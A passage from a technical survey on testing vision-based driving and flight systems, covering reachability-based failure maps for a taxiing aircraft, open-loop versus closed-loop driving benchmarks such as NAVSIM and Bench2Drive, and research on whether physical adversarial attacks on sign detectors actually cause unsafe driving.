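| 0 m | 3 | 0 m | 3 | 3 |
| 1 m | 2 | 2 m | 1 | 0 |
| 2 m | 1 | 3 m | 0 | 0 |

The runs that start at 1 m and 2 m both fail. Five images, one for each position, are enough to find both failures because the run from 1 m reuses the result for 2 m. Simulating every run separately would render the view from 2 m twice.

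A real aircraft moves continuously and lands between grid points, so the calculation becomes a differential equation:

$$\min\left\{\frac{\partial V}{\partial t} + \nabla V \cdot f(x, \hat\pi(x)),\ \ l(x) - V\right\} = 0, \qquad V(x,T) = l(x)$$

Here $\hat\pi(x)$ is the steering command that results from the image at state $x$, and $f$ is the aircraft's motion under that command. In the equation, $V = l$ if the aircraft is already as close to the edge as it will ever be. If its closest point comes later, $V$ stays constant as it moves. In the more common version of the method, described in *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026), the sign of the value shows whether any permitted control could avoid failure. Chakraborty and Bansal use only the network's commands, so the sign shows whether this particular system avoids failure.

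A grid with 101 values each for position across the runway, position along it and heading gave about 1.03 million states. X-Plane rendered an image for each state, and the network and controller turned it into a steering command. This took about 6.5 hours, whereas simulating a separate run from each state would have taken about 67.5 days.

### What the map shows

Chakraborty and Bansal drew a second map for an aircraft with perfect estimates. From some starting states, the aircraft fails on both maps because it is too close to the edge to turn in time. Failures that occur only with the real network can be attributed to perception. More of these starting states lie to the right of the centre line, because the camera is on the right wing and sees less of the runway from that side.

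For aircraft starting 110 m along the runway, the failure region was unusually large on the right. The simulated flight path showed that this was because the network misidentified a marking at the side of the runway as the centre line and steered towards it until the aircraft left the runway. When Chakraborty and Bansal painted over the marking in the images, the aircraft taxied successfully. It also succeeded at night, when the marking was too dark to see. Further along, at 190 m, some starts near the left edge failed only at night because the network couldn't detect the centre line. Averaging the errors over the whole runway would hide these opposite effects of darkness.

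A more detailed image test would have caught part of this. Near the runway's edges, a plot of the network's error by position and heading closely resembled the map of failures. But Chakraborty, Gupta and Bansal (2024), in *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, found some starts with a large error from which the aircraft recovered, and others with a small error from which it left the runway. Changing the threshold for a "large" error didn't fix the mismatch. For the second kind of start, an image test would have passed the image that began the failure, though it might have flagged a later one.

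The map's advantage over simulation is smaller than the difference between 6.5 hours and 67.5 days suggests. Random simulation hit the marking failure once in 145 runs on average, or about every 15 minutes at six seconds a run, so it would have found an example long before the map was finished. The map is much better for finding how far the failure extends, which takes simulation longer. Chakraborty and Bansal also compared their method with random and exhaustive simulation, not with a search guided by a robustness score.

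### Why the grid stays small

Each varying quantity multiplies the number of grid points. With 101 values per quantity, a grid over three quantities requires about a million images, and a grid over five requires about 10 billion. At the speed of the taxiing study, the five-quantity grid would take seven and a half years. Rain, the time of day and the position of another vehicle would each add at least one more quantity.

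Chakraborty and Bansal mapped failures across five state variables for a wheeled robot that navigates an office by camera, but they used only 51 values for each of the two position coordinates and 21 each for the heading and the two speeds. This still required 24 million images and took 6.5 days. Using the map, they found a glass door that the robot drove into, gaps too narrow for it, and one wall that the network treated as open space until they changed the wall's colour.

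Chakraborty and colleagues later replaced the grid with a second neural network that learns the value function from about a million sampled states. This let them include three times of day and two kinds of cloud cover. The work took about 15 hours, compared with an estimated 19 for a grid, and they expect the saving to grow with more dimensions. The learned value function is an approximation, but so is the grid, because it contains no images from between its points.

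They also used the map to label images by whether they led to failure, and trained a detector on the labels. When the detector flags an image, the aircraft slows slightly. This reduced the share of starts that led to failure from 25.75% to 14.83%. If the new map also covered only ten seconds, as the original did, some of the gain may come from slower aircraft that hadn't reached the edge by then.

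### Searches since 2025

In a drone-testing competition held since 2024, entrants place box-shaped obstacles to make a drone running PX4-Avoidance, an open-source vision-based obstacle-avoidance system, fly dangerously close to them. *Pseudo-Random UAV Test Generation Using Low-Fidelity Path Simulator* (2025) gives the danger threshold as 1.5 m and reports that one simulated flight takes several minutes. To save time, the entry it describes first tries layouts in a crude simulator that is about ten times as fast. The competition scores both how close the drone gets to the obstacles and how much the tests differ from each other, according to *Symmetry-Aware Surrogate-Assisted Testing of UAVs* (2026).

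A search that only minimises distance tends to find the same crash repeatedly. *From Conflicts to Collisions* (2026) compared such a search, AV-Fuzzer, with one that sets up different conflicts between road users. Both found a similar number of collisions in driving software, but AV-Fuzzer found 5 types of collision on average, while the other search found 11.

Similar searches now test robots that use camera images to follow instructions in everyday language. *FATE-VLA* (2026) trains a model to predict which scenes will cause failures. It found more failures, and more varied ones, than random testing did on four robot control networks. *Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation* (2026) gives low priority to scenes in which the robot always fails, since these may be impossible for any robot. The robots in *RoboLab* (2026) succeeded in 90% to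 100% of trials under large changes in lighting, but often needed the wrist camera to stay close to its usual position.

For cars, researchers also use the dangerous scenes they generate as training data. *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (2026) aims its scenes at a particular driving network with the help of a stand-in trained to imitate it. These are the collision rates of two networks on NeuroNCAP, a closed-loop test with realistic images:

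| Extra training data | SparseDrive | DiffusionDrive |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.0% | 37.5% |
| Variations of the car's own path | 23.8% | 34.7% |
| Dangerous scenes from fixed rules | 17.9% | 34.3% |
| Dangerous scenes not aimed at any network | 19.1% | 38.8% |
| Dangerous scenes aimed at the network | 12.2% | 19.2% |

*CriticalScenes* (Theocharous, Caesar and Zhang, 2026) reports a similar improvement for SparseDrive, from 52.7% to 28.2%, but little improvement for another network, UniAD. SparseDrive's starting rates are far apart in the two studies, probably because the test conditions differed, so its final rates aren't comparable either.

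DiffusionDrive had by far the lowest collision rate in closed-loop driving when it was trained on the targeted scenes. In an open-loop test on replayed dangerous scenes, however, it scored worse with that training data than with any of the three alternatives, so relying on the open-loop test would have led to the wrong choice of training data.

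## Do scores on recorded data predict how well a car drives?

DiffusionDrive is only one network, so its conflicting results can't show how often open-loop and closed-loop tests disagree. Several research groups have compared the two kinds of test on more networks. Scores based on how closely a network copies a human driver's steering or path were poor predictors of how well it drove. A newer kind of score, based on whether the planned path avoids collisions and makes progress, was a much better predictor in a comparison of eight networks.

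### Three steering networks

Doubts about offline scores date back to at least 2018. That year, Codevilla and colleagues warned that offline results for camera-based driving networks may not explain well how the networks actually drive, according to *Stabilizing Trajectory Outputs in End-to-End Autonomous Driving via SC-IMM Based Teacher Signals* (Kim and Kong, 2026).

Ul Haq and colleagues tested three steering networks, Autumn, Chauffeur and Komanda, in 90 simulated scenarios each. They described each scenario by 32 attributes, such as road type and weather, and chose the 90 so that every pair of attribute values occurs together at least once. The simulator supplied the correct steering angles for the offline test and the images for both tests, so a difference in image quality can't explain why the results differ.

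Ul Haq and colleagues counted a network as passing offline if its mean absolute error was below 2.5°, and online if the car stayed within about 1 m of the centre of the lane. They chose 2.5° to match that distance, because a car heading 2.5° off course at 30 km/h moves about 1 m sideways in 2.7 seconds, which they take as a cautious estimate of a driver's reaction time.

| Network | Passed both | Failed both | Passed offline, failed online | Failed offline, passed online |
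|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn | 13 | 36 | 40 | 1 |
| Chauffeur | 18 | 15 | 57 | 0 |
| Komanda | 13 | 23 | 53 | 1 |

Offline and online tests disagreed in 46% of the scenarios for Autumn, 63% for Chauffeur and 60% for Komanda. In 150 of the 152 disagreements, the network passed offline and failed online. In the other two, it narrowly failed offline but passed online because the road was too short for the car to drift past the online limit. In Ul Haq and colleagues' earlier study of Autumn and Chauffeur, the network passed offline and failed online in all 39 disagreements.

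The pass marks explain some of this disagreement. The calculation behind the offline limit of 2.5° treats a steering error as a fixed error in heading. If the front wheels instead stay turned 2.5° too far, the car follows a curve, and a typical car would be about 4 m off course after 2.7 seconds. A simulated drive also lasts longer than that. The offline limit is therefore easier to meet than the online one. Halving the offline limit changed the counts, but the two tests still disagreed in many scenarios.

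Another of their measures, rank correlation, doesn't depend on the limits. It compares how two scores order the same cases, and runs from −1 (opposite orders) through 0 (no relation) to 1 (the same order). The rank correlation between steering error and distance from the lane centre was positive but below 0.5 for all three networks.

The networks failed 224 of the 270 simulated drives (83%). When a network failed offline, it also failed the drive in 74 of 76 cases (97%). When it passed offline, it still failed the drive in 150 of 194 cases (77%), so in this study a good offline score was weak evidence that a network would drive well. All three networks had easily passed on 5,614 images from a real drive in sunny weather, with mean errors of 0.9° to 1.4°.

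Ul Haq and colleagues then looked for conditions in which the tests agree, so that engineers could skip the simulation in those conditions. They used a learning algorithm to generate rules based on the scenario's attributes, then ran more simulations to narrow the uncertainty in each rule's accuracy to about ten percentage points either way. The best rule for predicting agreement applied to Chauffeur on straight roads with paved surroundings, where the tests agreed 71% of the time. An early estimate from fewer scenarios was 90%.

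One rule for Autumn, which was 95% accurate, predicted that the offline test and the drive would disagree on curved roads. Nearly every disagreement was an offline pass followed by a failed drive, so Autumn's offline score is least useful on curves. The rules also differed between networks, so a rule learned on one gives no guidance for another.

### Copying the recorded path

For planners, the networks that output a path instead of a steering angle, the traditional open-loop score is the average displacement error, also called path error or L2 error. If $p_k$ is the planned position at the $k$-th future moment and $r_k$ is where the human driver was at that moment, then

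$$\text{ADE} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \lVert p_k - r_k \rVert$$

The final displacement error uses only the last moment.

*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes two results that damaged trust in open-loop scores. In 2023, Dauner and colleagues found no meaningful correlation between displacement errors and closed-loop driving. In that year's nuPlan Challenge, a planning competition, the entry with the best open-loop score drove poorly in closed-loop tests. In 2024, Li and colleagues showed that a simple network could match the best open-loop scores on nuScenes, a public dataset of city driving, using only the car's own speed and acceleration and no information about the road or other traffic.

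A network that receives no camera images can score well because a car usually continues moving as it was. Suppose a car is travelling at 10 m/s in each of 100 recordings. In 95 of them it continues at that speed, and in the other five the driver brakes for a red light and stops within three seconds. A network that always predicts constant speed is exactly right in the first 95. In the other five, it predicts 30 m of travel when the car covers 15 m. Its mean final error is $5 \times 15 / 100 = 0.75$ m. A planner that stops for every red light but has a final error of 0.8 m in each recording gets a worse score.

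AD-MLP, a planner that uses the car's own motion and a navigation command but no camera, drove poorly when Lin and colleagues tested it. It completed 13% of the route on average and had the lowest overall driving score of nine systems, 6.5 out of 100. It also had the best collision score of the nine, probably because it covered so little ground.

Open-loop tests can also expose a weak planner if the recordings are varied enough. *DriveE2E* (2025) ran five planners through open-loop and closed-loop tests using recordings with more varied driving than nuScenes. AD-MLP had the highest path error and also drove worst, while UniAD and VAD did well in both tests. This suggests that path error is misleading partly because people usually compute it on easy recordings. *DriveE2E* still concludes that closed-loop tests are essential, because open-loop results didn't always match closed-loop ones.

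### How NAVSIM scores a plan

NAVSIM, the benchmark that moves a simulated car along a planned path for a few seconds, doesn't measure the distance to the human driver's path. It checks the plan against rules and combines the results into the PDM Score:

$$\text{PDMS} = \text{NC} \times \text{DAC} \times \frac{5\,\text{TTC} + 2\,\text{C} + 5\,\text{EP}}{12}$$

NC stands for no at-fault collision and DAC for drivable area compliance (staying on the parts of the road meant for driving). A serious violation of either sets the whole score to zero. TTC (time to collision) measures whether the car comes too close to a crash, C is comfort, and EP (ego progress) is progress along the route.

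A plan that breaks no rule but makes 80% of the possible progress scores $(5 + 2 + 4)/12 = 0.92$. If the same plan runs onto the pavement, it scores 0, even if it is only half a metre from the recorded path. A plan that makes no progress but otherwise gets full marks scores $7/12 = 0.58$.

A newer version, the Extended PDM Score, adds checks on traffic lights, driving direction and lane keeping. It also ignores a violation if the human driver committed it too.

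### How Bench2Drive scores a drive

Bench2Drive is a closed-loop benchmark with 220 short routes in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. The routes cover 44 kinds of interaction with other road users, who react to what the car does. For each route $i$, the driving score multiplies the percentage of the route completed, $\text{RC}_i$, by a penalty factor $p$ for each infraction, and then averages over all $n$ routes:

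$$\text{DS} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \text{RC}_i \prod_j p_j^{(i)}$$

The factor is 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.6 for hitting a vehicle and 0.7 for running a red light. A car that finishes its route after hitting one vehicle and running one red light scores $100 \times 0.6 \times 0.7 = 42$. The benchmark also reports a success rate, the share of routes completed without any infraction.

Researchers use two versions of the driving score. The original CARLA rules multiply the score by 0.7 each time the car drives too slowly, while Bench2Drive's rules report speed separately and allow more time. The planner Hydra-NeXt scores 65.9 under the CARLA rules and 73.9 under Bench2Drive's, so scores are only comparable when they use the same rules.

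### Does path error predict the driving score?

Wang and colleagues collected published results for seven planners with both a path error and a driving score under the original CARLA rules. Ranking each column from lowest to highest gives:

| Planner | Path error | Rank | Driving score | Rank | Squared rank difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 0.73 m | 1 | 37.7 | 2 | 1 |
| Hydra-MDP | 0.82 m | 2 | 52.8 | 6 | 16 |
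| VAD | 0.91 m | 3 | 39.4 | 3 | 0 |
| Hydra-NeXt | 0.92 m | 4 | 65.9 | 7 | 9 |
| ThinkTwice | 0.95 m | 5 | 39.9 | 4 | 1 |
| DriveAdapter | 1.01 m | 6 | 42.9 | 5 | 1 |
| TCP | 1.70 m | 7 | 23.6 | 1 | 36 |

With $d_i$ as the difference between a planner's two ranks, the rank correlation is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)} = 1 - \frac{6 \times 64}{7 \times 48} \approx -0.14$$

Wang and colleagues report a correlation of −0.36 between path error and driving score, but their table yields −0.14. Both are far from −1, the value to expect if lower path error reliably went with better driving. UniAD had the lowest path error but the second-worst driving score. The path errors of VAD and Hydra-NeXt were within a centimetre of each other, but their driving scores were 26 points apart.

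However, seven planners is a very small sample. A standard approximation gives a 95% interval of about −0.8 to 0.7 for the correlation, so these data alone can't rule out a fairly strong relation. The result also depends on TCP, which was worst on both measures. Without TCP, the correlation is about +0.37, which would mean that planners with larger path errors tended to drive better.

### Does the NAVSIM score do better?

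For the NAVSIM score, Wang and colleagues found eight planners with results on both benchmarks, this time under Bench2Drive's own rules:

| Planner | NAVSIM score | Progress (EP) | Driving score | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DriveSuprim | 93.5 | 91.3 | 83.0 | 60% |
| SparseDriveV2 | 92.0 | 88.6 | 89.2 | 70% |
| SafeDrive | 91.6 | 84.3 | 66.8 | 42% |
| VADv2 | 89.3 | 82.3 | 76.2 | 50% |
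| Hydra-NeXt | 88.6 | 81.8 | 73.9 | 50% |
| WoTE | 88.3 | 81.9 | 61.7 | 31% |
| Hydra-MDP | 86.5 | 78.7 | 60.0 | 30% |
| UniAD | 83.4 | 78.8 | 45.8 | 16% |

The rank correlation between the NAVSIM score and the driving score is 0.90, and only 3 of the 28 pairs of planners change order between the two. DriveSuprim and SparseDriveV2 swap first and second place. SafeDrive is third on NAVSIM but fifth in driving, where VADv2 and Hydra-NeXt move ahead of it.

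It is unclear why SafeDrive drops in the closed loop. Wang and colleagues attribute this to excessive caution. SafeDrive has the best scores of the eight planners for collisions, drivable area and time to collision, and they argue that the closed-loop test penalizes it for driving too slowly. Their own data don't fit this explanation well, because SafeDrive's progress score is the third highest, above those of both planners that move ahead of it in the closed-loop ranking. The driving scores in this comparison also follow the rules that report slow driving separately, so those penalties shouldn't affect them.

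The correlation of 0.90 is also uncertain, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.5 to 0.98 by the same approximation. Three weak planners, UniAD, Hydra-MDP and WoTE, rank last in the same order on both benchmarks, which raises the correlation. Among the other five it is 0.6, which is the more relevant figure for a developer choosing between good planners. A planner's driving score can also vary by about 5 points between runs, more than the gap between VADv2 and Hydra-NeXt, and most of the published scores seem to come from single runs.

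The numbers also come from several papers, and the planners differ in sensors, network size and training data. Wang and colleagues left out planners whose two results clearly came from different configurations, but they acknowledge that smaller differences may remain.

They compared only the original NAVSIM score this way. For five planners, their tables also list the extended score:

| Planner | Extended score | Driving score |
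|---|---|---|
| SparseDriveV2 | 90.1 | 89.2 |
| SafeDrive | 87.5 | 66.8 |
| DiffRefiner | 87.4 | 87.1 |
| DriveSuprim | 87.1 | 83.0 |
| VADv2 | 85.8 | 76.2 |

The rank correlation here is only 0.4. SafeDrive and DiffRefiner are 0.1 points apart on the extended score and 20 points apart in driving. Five planners are too few to show that the extended score is worse than the original, but the results don't suggest that its extra checks help.

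### Progress predicts better than collisions

Of the parts of the NAVSIM score, progress correlates most strongly with the driving score, at 0.83, compared with only 0.45 for collisions. All eight planners avoid at-fault collisions in 97.8% to 99.5% of cases, so the collision score hardly separates them, and its lower correlation doesn't mean that collisions matter less. Their progress scores vary more, from 78.7 to 91.3. The driving score also multiplies everything by route completion, which rewards progress directly.

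Wang and colleagues propose a shorter formula, NC × DAC × EP, which also reaches 0.90. They found it using the same eight planners. Adding DAC and EP gives 0.90 too. With so few planners, many formulas rank them in much the same order, so choosing between the formulas requires new data.

*iPad* (2025) reports a similar pattern within one planner. It compares 20 versions saved late in training, using scores like NAVSIM's for the open-loop test and Bench2Drive for the closed-loop test. Versions with higher overall or progress scores tended to drive better, while those with better collision or comfort scores tended to drive worse. The versions may differ only slightly, so these correlations could be unreliable.

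*iPad* suggests that the collision result may come from replayed traffic, which doesn't react. If the planner pulls out where a real driver would have slowed to let it in, the replayed car drives on and the test records a collision. Wang and colleagues also describe the opposite error, in which a tight lane change can look safe in replay because the car behind keeps to its recorded path. In Bench2Drive, that car may brake or swerve and cause a new hazard. For the comfort result, *iPad* points to Bench2Drive's many emergencies, in which braking hard is correct.

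### The case for open-loop scores

Open-loop tests are fast and repeatable. Wang and colleagues say that a closed-loop evaluation in CARLA takes hours per model and that open-loop evaluation is orders of magnitude faster. A network also gets almost exactly the same score each time it is tested on the same recordings. A developer who compares fifty versions of a planner in a week may have no other practical way to narrow them down.

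The scores are probably more trustworthy when the versions are closely related. Researchers at Waymo, the robotaxi company, reported in 2025 that open-loop error and closed-loop failures fall together as a single type of network gets more data and computing power. According to Wang and colleagues, the failure rate follows a power law:

$$\eta(C) = aC^{b} + K_\eta$$

Here $C$ is the amount of computation, $b$ is negative, and $K_\eta$ is the failure rate that remains however much computation developers add. For instance, if $b$ were −0.1, ten times the computation would remove about a fifth of the failures above $K_\eta$. The relation doesn't hold across different types of network, so developers can't use it to tell which of two designs is better.

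Open-loop scores can mislead even within one type of network. For example, the version of DiffusionDrive that drove best had the worst open-loop score. But its versions differed in the kind of extra training data they used, whereas Waymo's researchers scaled up training. Open-loop scores may therefore predict fairly well whether more of the same training improves driving, but poorly whether adding new dangerous scenes does.

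### Two mismatches between training and driving

Lin and colleagues trace the gap to two mismatches. In simplified form, a network that learns from recordings solves

$$\min_\pi \sum_t \mathbb{E}_{(s_t, a_t)\,\sim\,\text{expert}}\ \lVert a_t - \pi(s_t)\rVert^2$$

while good closed-loop driving means solving

$$\max_\pi \sum_t \mathbb{E}_{s_t\,\sim\,\pi}\ r(s_t, \pi(s_t))$$

In both formulas, $\pi$ is the driving network, $s_t$ is the situation at time $t$, and $a_t$ is the expert's action. The reward $r$ is high for outcomes such as staying in lane and low for ones such as crashing.

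The first formula uses situations from the expert's driving, and the second uses situations from the network's own driving. This observation mismatch includes induced distribution shift, through which small errors compound, and any difference between real and simulated images.

The formulas also have different objectives, which is the objective mismatch. The first penalises distance from the expert's action, while the second rewards good outcomes. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two paths that are equally far from the expert's, one smooth and the other full of needless hard braking and acceleration.

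The imitation objective can give a crash a lower error than a safe plan. Suppose an obstacle is in the lane, and half of all drivers pass it 2 m to the left and half 2 m to the right. A plan to pass on the left has an average squared error of $\tfrac12 \times 0 + \tfrac12 \times 4^2 = 8$, while a plan to drive straight into the obstacle has an error of $2^2 = 4$. Guan and colleagues note that predicting a single path can average over several valid ones in this way, which is one reason newer planners propose many candidate paths and choose between them.

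### Which mismatch is larger?

Lin and colleagues call the observation mismatch minor based on their comparison of real and rendered images. That comparison tests only the renderer. It doesn't measure the effect of drifting off the recorded route, and this drift may be why UniAD's prediction error grew once it was driving.

Their closed-loop results give a rough idea of both effects:

| System | Overall driving score |
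|---|---|
| UniAD | 19.4 |
| Comparison network BC-Safe, with generated drives | 33.6 |
| Comparison diffusion network, with generated drives | 45.1 |
| UniAD with add-ons trained on generated drives, including a model of long-term outcomes | 66.4 |

The generated drives mainly address the observation mismatch, because they show the network views from off the recorded route. The model of long-term outcomes mainly addresses the objective mismatch. Both seem to help, but we can't tell from the table how much each contributes, because the networks in the middle rows aren't UniAD and because Lin and colleagues kept the generated drives with the highest rewards, so that data also contain some information about good outcomes.

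The NAVSIM comparison suggests that the objective is a larger problem than the observation mismatch. In NAVSIM, the planner receives no new images after it makes its plan, so the mismatch remains and the test differs mainly in what it measures. Three planners appear in both of Wang and colleagues' comparisons. Path error ranks UniAD first, Hydra-MDP second and Hydra-NeXt third, which is the reverse of how well they drive. The NAVSIM score ranks them correctly.

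However, this evidence is about how planners rank. UniAD scores 83.4 on NAVSIM but completes only 16% of Bench2Drive routes without an infraction. If drift affects every planner to a similar degree, NAVSIM can rank them correctly and still greatly overstate how well each one drives.

Training directly on a rule-based score also doesn't fully solve the problem. Yang and colleagues report that developers now commonly use the NAVSIM score as a training reward. *Beyond the Benchmark* (2026) cites closed-loop studies in which open-loop gains didn't reliably improve safety, and fine-tuning on an open-loop reward could reduce safety margin in exchange for progress. The correlation of 0.90, which came partly from older planners that learned by imitation, may not hold for planners trained to raise their NAVSIM scores.

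Some of the gap may come from how well the controller can follow the planner's path, rather than from either mismatch. *Guiding End-to-End Driving Models with Endpoint-Constrained Trajectory Optimization* (2026) argues that a path can score well open-loop even though the controller has trouble following its intermediate points. Its method makes a finished plan physically smoother without moving the end point, so the final displacement error stays the same. This change was enough to win a closed-loop driving challenge.

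Kim and Kong addressed a related problem, plans that change abruptly from one image to the next. They added smoother versions of the expert's paths to the planner's training data and kept the same controller. On 100 simulated routes, the planner's driving score rose from 58.7 to 75.1, and its collisions fell from 5.1 to 1.9 per kilometre. They didn't report path errors, so it's unclear whether an open-loop score would have shown the improvement.

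## Which perception errors matter to safety and which are harmless?

A network that passes a test on stored images can still steer a car off the road, and the test can also penalize a network for errors that would never endanger anyone. Suppose a car is travelling at 30 mph (13.4 m/s) and its detector misses two objects in the same image: a parked car 20 m behind and a pedestrian 20 m ahead. Both misses lower the detector's recall, the share of real objects it finds, by the same amount. The detector could miss the parked car in every image without affecting the drive. If the moving car brakes for the pedestrian at 6 m/s², it stops in $13.4^2/(2 \times 6)$, or about 15 m, with 5 m to spare. At ten images a second, it covers 1.3 m between images, so the detector can miss the pedestrian in three images in a row and the car can still stop in time. After ten missed images, the car has only 6.6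 m left for braking and hits the pedestrian at about 22 mph.

### Attacks that fool the detector but not the car

Much of the evidence on harmless errors comes from security research. In a physical adversarial attack, someone alters a real object, for example with a printed sticker, so that a detector misses it. Researchers had mostly judged these attacks by the share of images in which the detector failed. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2023) measured whether the attacks also make a car run a stop sign.

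The researchers filmed printed stop signs on a real road from 45 m to 4 m away and recorded how often four detectors found them in each of nine distance ranges. They then deleted detections at random to match those rates in a simulator running a complete driving system, with a tracker, a planner and a controller. The simulated car approached the sign at 25, 30 and 35 mph, with ten runs at each speed.

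Their detection rates also show how often each detector missed an ordinary sign, averaged over the same nine ranges:

| Detector | Ordinary sign missed | Altered sign missed | Altered sign: runs past the stop line |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO v2 | 66% | 71% | 0% |
| YOLO v3 (two attacks) | 44% | 53% for each | 0% |
| YOLO v5 | 26% | 41% | 0% |
| Faster R-CNN | 0% | 5% | 0% |

The five attacks had an average success rate of 45%, but none caused a violation at any speed where the car reliably stopped for an ordinary sign. The 45% also exaggerates what the attacks did to the detectors. The same average for ordinary signs is 36%, mainly because three of the four detectors can't find any stop sign more than 40 m away.

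The rates by distance explain why the car still stopped. These are for YOLO v3 and one of its two attacks:

| Distance | 5–15 m | 15–20 m | 20–25 m | 25–45 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sign detected | 100% | 100% | 80% | 0% to 12% |
| Altered sign detected | 100% | 90% | 38% | 0% |

At 30 mph, the car has to start braking about 15 m from the sign. Most of the misses happened farther away, before the car needed to brake. By 15 m, the tracker had picked up the sign, and it drops an object only after several misses in a row. If it drops an object after six misses, and each image has an independent 10% chance of a miss, the chance that six given images are all misses is about one in a million.

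That independence comes from the simulation, which deleted detections at random. Real misses often come one after another, so a real tracker might lose the sign more often. Ten trials per speed is also a small sample. If a car runs the sign in none of them, the true rate could still be as high as 26% at 95% confidence.

Other tests in the same study show that harmless detection errors can become harmful when the car brakes more gently. At 35 mph, a car stops in about 20 m if it brakes at 6 m/s², but needs 36 m at 3.4 m/s². With the gentler braking, the car using YOLO v5 ran the altered sign in 20% of runs with one tracker setting and 50% with another. The detector made the same errors as before, but its misses at 30 m now mattered because the car had to start braking farther from the sign. Some of these violations might have happened with an ordinary sign too, since YOLO v5 detects one in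 only 25% of images at 35 to 40 m.

An existing attack that hides pedestrians caused collisions in 47% of runs on average, even without the gentler braking. YOLO v3 missed the pedestrian in 32% of images at 15 to 20 m, compared with 10% to 13% for the altered stop signs. Wang, Luo and colleagues redesigned the stop-sign attacks to account for the whole driving system. The average share of images in which the sign was missed rose by only about a third, but violations went from none to about 70% of runs.

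### Tests on commercial cars

In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) later tested such attacks on four recent car models from best-selling US brands. They drove the cars past altered stop and speed-limit signs, testing 30 combinations of attack, sign and car three times each. In 28 combinations, the car displayed the correct sign every time. In the other two, which both involved stop signs and the same car, the attack worked every time. The papers that introduced the attacks had reported an average success rate of 52% on networks the attacks weren't designed for.

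Three of the four cars, after detecting a sign for one second, still had it in memory a minute after the researchers hid it. They cleared it only when they passed the spot where it had stood. This memory makes missed signs less harmful and false signs more harmful. If a car has ten independent chances to detect a sign and an attack hides it with a probability of 90% each time, the sign stays hidden throughout with a probability of only $0.9^{10}$, or 35%. If an attack instead makes a false sign appear with a probability of just 10% each time, the car registers it at least once with a probability of 65%. When Wang, Xie and colleagues recalculated earlier results to allow for this memory, some attacks with reported success rates of 50% to 90% had rates of 6.6% or less.

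Memory can't be the only reason that most attacks failed. The one car without it resisted all six stop-sign attacks, and the car that two attacks fooled had it. The attackers designed their patterns against publicly available networks, and the patterns may not have worked on the manufacturers' own. The test was also easy because the cars drove at 5 mph in sunshine. At that speed, they had about 22 seconds to detect a sign from 50 m away, compared with less than 4 seconds at 30 mph. The researchers judged success by the sign on the car's display, so the results don't show how a car that brakes for signs by itself would have behaved.

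### Why steering errors look less harmless

Ul Haq and colleagues found hardly any scenario in which a steering network failed the image test but drove safely, which seems to conflict with these results. One reason is that their image test averages the error over a whole drive. Suppose a network's steering is wrong by 10° in one image and by 0.5° in the other 99. Its mean error is about 0.6°, far below their limit of 2.5°, so it passes. At 30 km/h and ten images a second, a heading error of 10° for one image moves the car about 14 cm sideways. A test that judged every image separately would count this harmless error as a failure, but a test of the average error does not.

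Averaging can't fully explain the conflict, though, because the attack results are averages too. YOLO v2 missed the altered sign in 71% of images over the whole approach, but the car still stopped when driving at 25 mph.

A bigger difference is which images matter to each task. Every output of a steering network moves the car, so a high average error usually means the car was off course for much of the drive. A car approaching a stop sign needs only a few detections in a row before it has to brake, because the tracker then keeps the sign. At the speeds where the car stopped for ordinary signs, the detectors still found the altered signs in 76% to 100% of images from the 5 m stretch where braking had to begin. An image test limited to that stretch would have rated most of the attacks as weak, which agrees with what the car did.

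### Scoring errors by their effect on the plan

Choosing the important stretch by hand works for a stop sign, but city traffic has too many kinds of situation for that. Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020), in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, let a planner determine which errors count. They run the planner once with the true objects $o^*$ and once with the detected objects $\hat o$, and compare the results:

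$$\text{PKL} = \sum_{\Delta} D_{\text{KL}}\big(p(x_{t+\Delta} \mid o^*)\ \|\ p(x_{t+\Delta} \mid \hat o)\big)$$

Here $p(x_{t+\Delta} \mid o)$ is the planner's probability for each position the car could be in after $\Delta$ seconds, up to four seconds ahead. $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_i P_i \ln \frac{P_i}{Q_i}$$

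It is zero if the two sets are identical, so a perfect detector scores zero. Here is an invented planner with only two options, driving on and stopping:

| Detector's error | Drive on / stop, true objects | Drive on / stop, detected objects | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misses a parked car behind | 90% / 10% | 90% / 10% | 0 |
| Misses a pedestrian ahead | 5% / 95% | 90% / 10% | 2.0 |
| Reports a pedestrian who isn't there | 90% / 10% | 5% / 95% | 2.4 |

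The score distinguishes missing the parked car from missing the pedestrian, which recall can't do. But because it measures how much the plan changes and not how much harm follows, it rates the false alarm as worse than the missed pedestrian, which most people would call more dangerous.

Philion and colleagues trained a planner on 1.2 million vehicle paths from nuScenes and used it to score detection errors. When they deleted vehicles from the detector's output, this score got worse the closer or faster those vehicles were, while the dataset's standard detection score stayed about the same. They then picked scenes where the two scores ranked a pair of error sets differently, and asked people online which set was more dangerous. In 79% of 730 responses, the raters agreed with the planner-based score. However, the raters weren't experts, and some of their comments suggested they had misunderstood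 the task. The study also didn't test whether the errors that looked more dangerous to people cause more crashes.

The divergence also assumes some randomness in the controller or the data, so *Control-Aware Prediction Objectives for Autonomous Driving* (McAllister, Wulfe and colleagues, 2022) avoids it. For a planner that always outputs one definite path, the divergence is zero if the path stays the same and infinite if it changes at all, so a 1 cm change gets the same value as a change that causes a crash.

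### Training a network to avoid the costly errors

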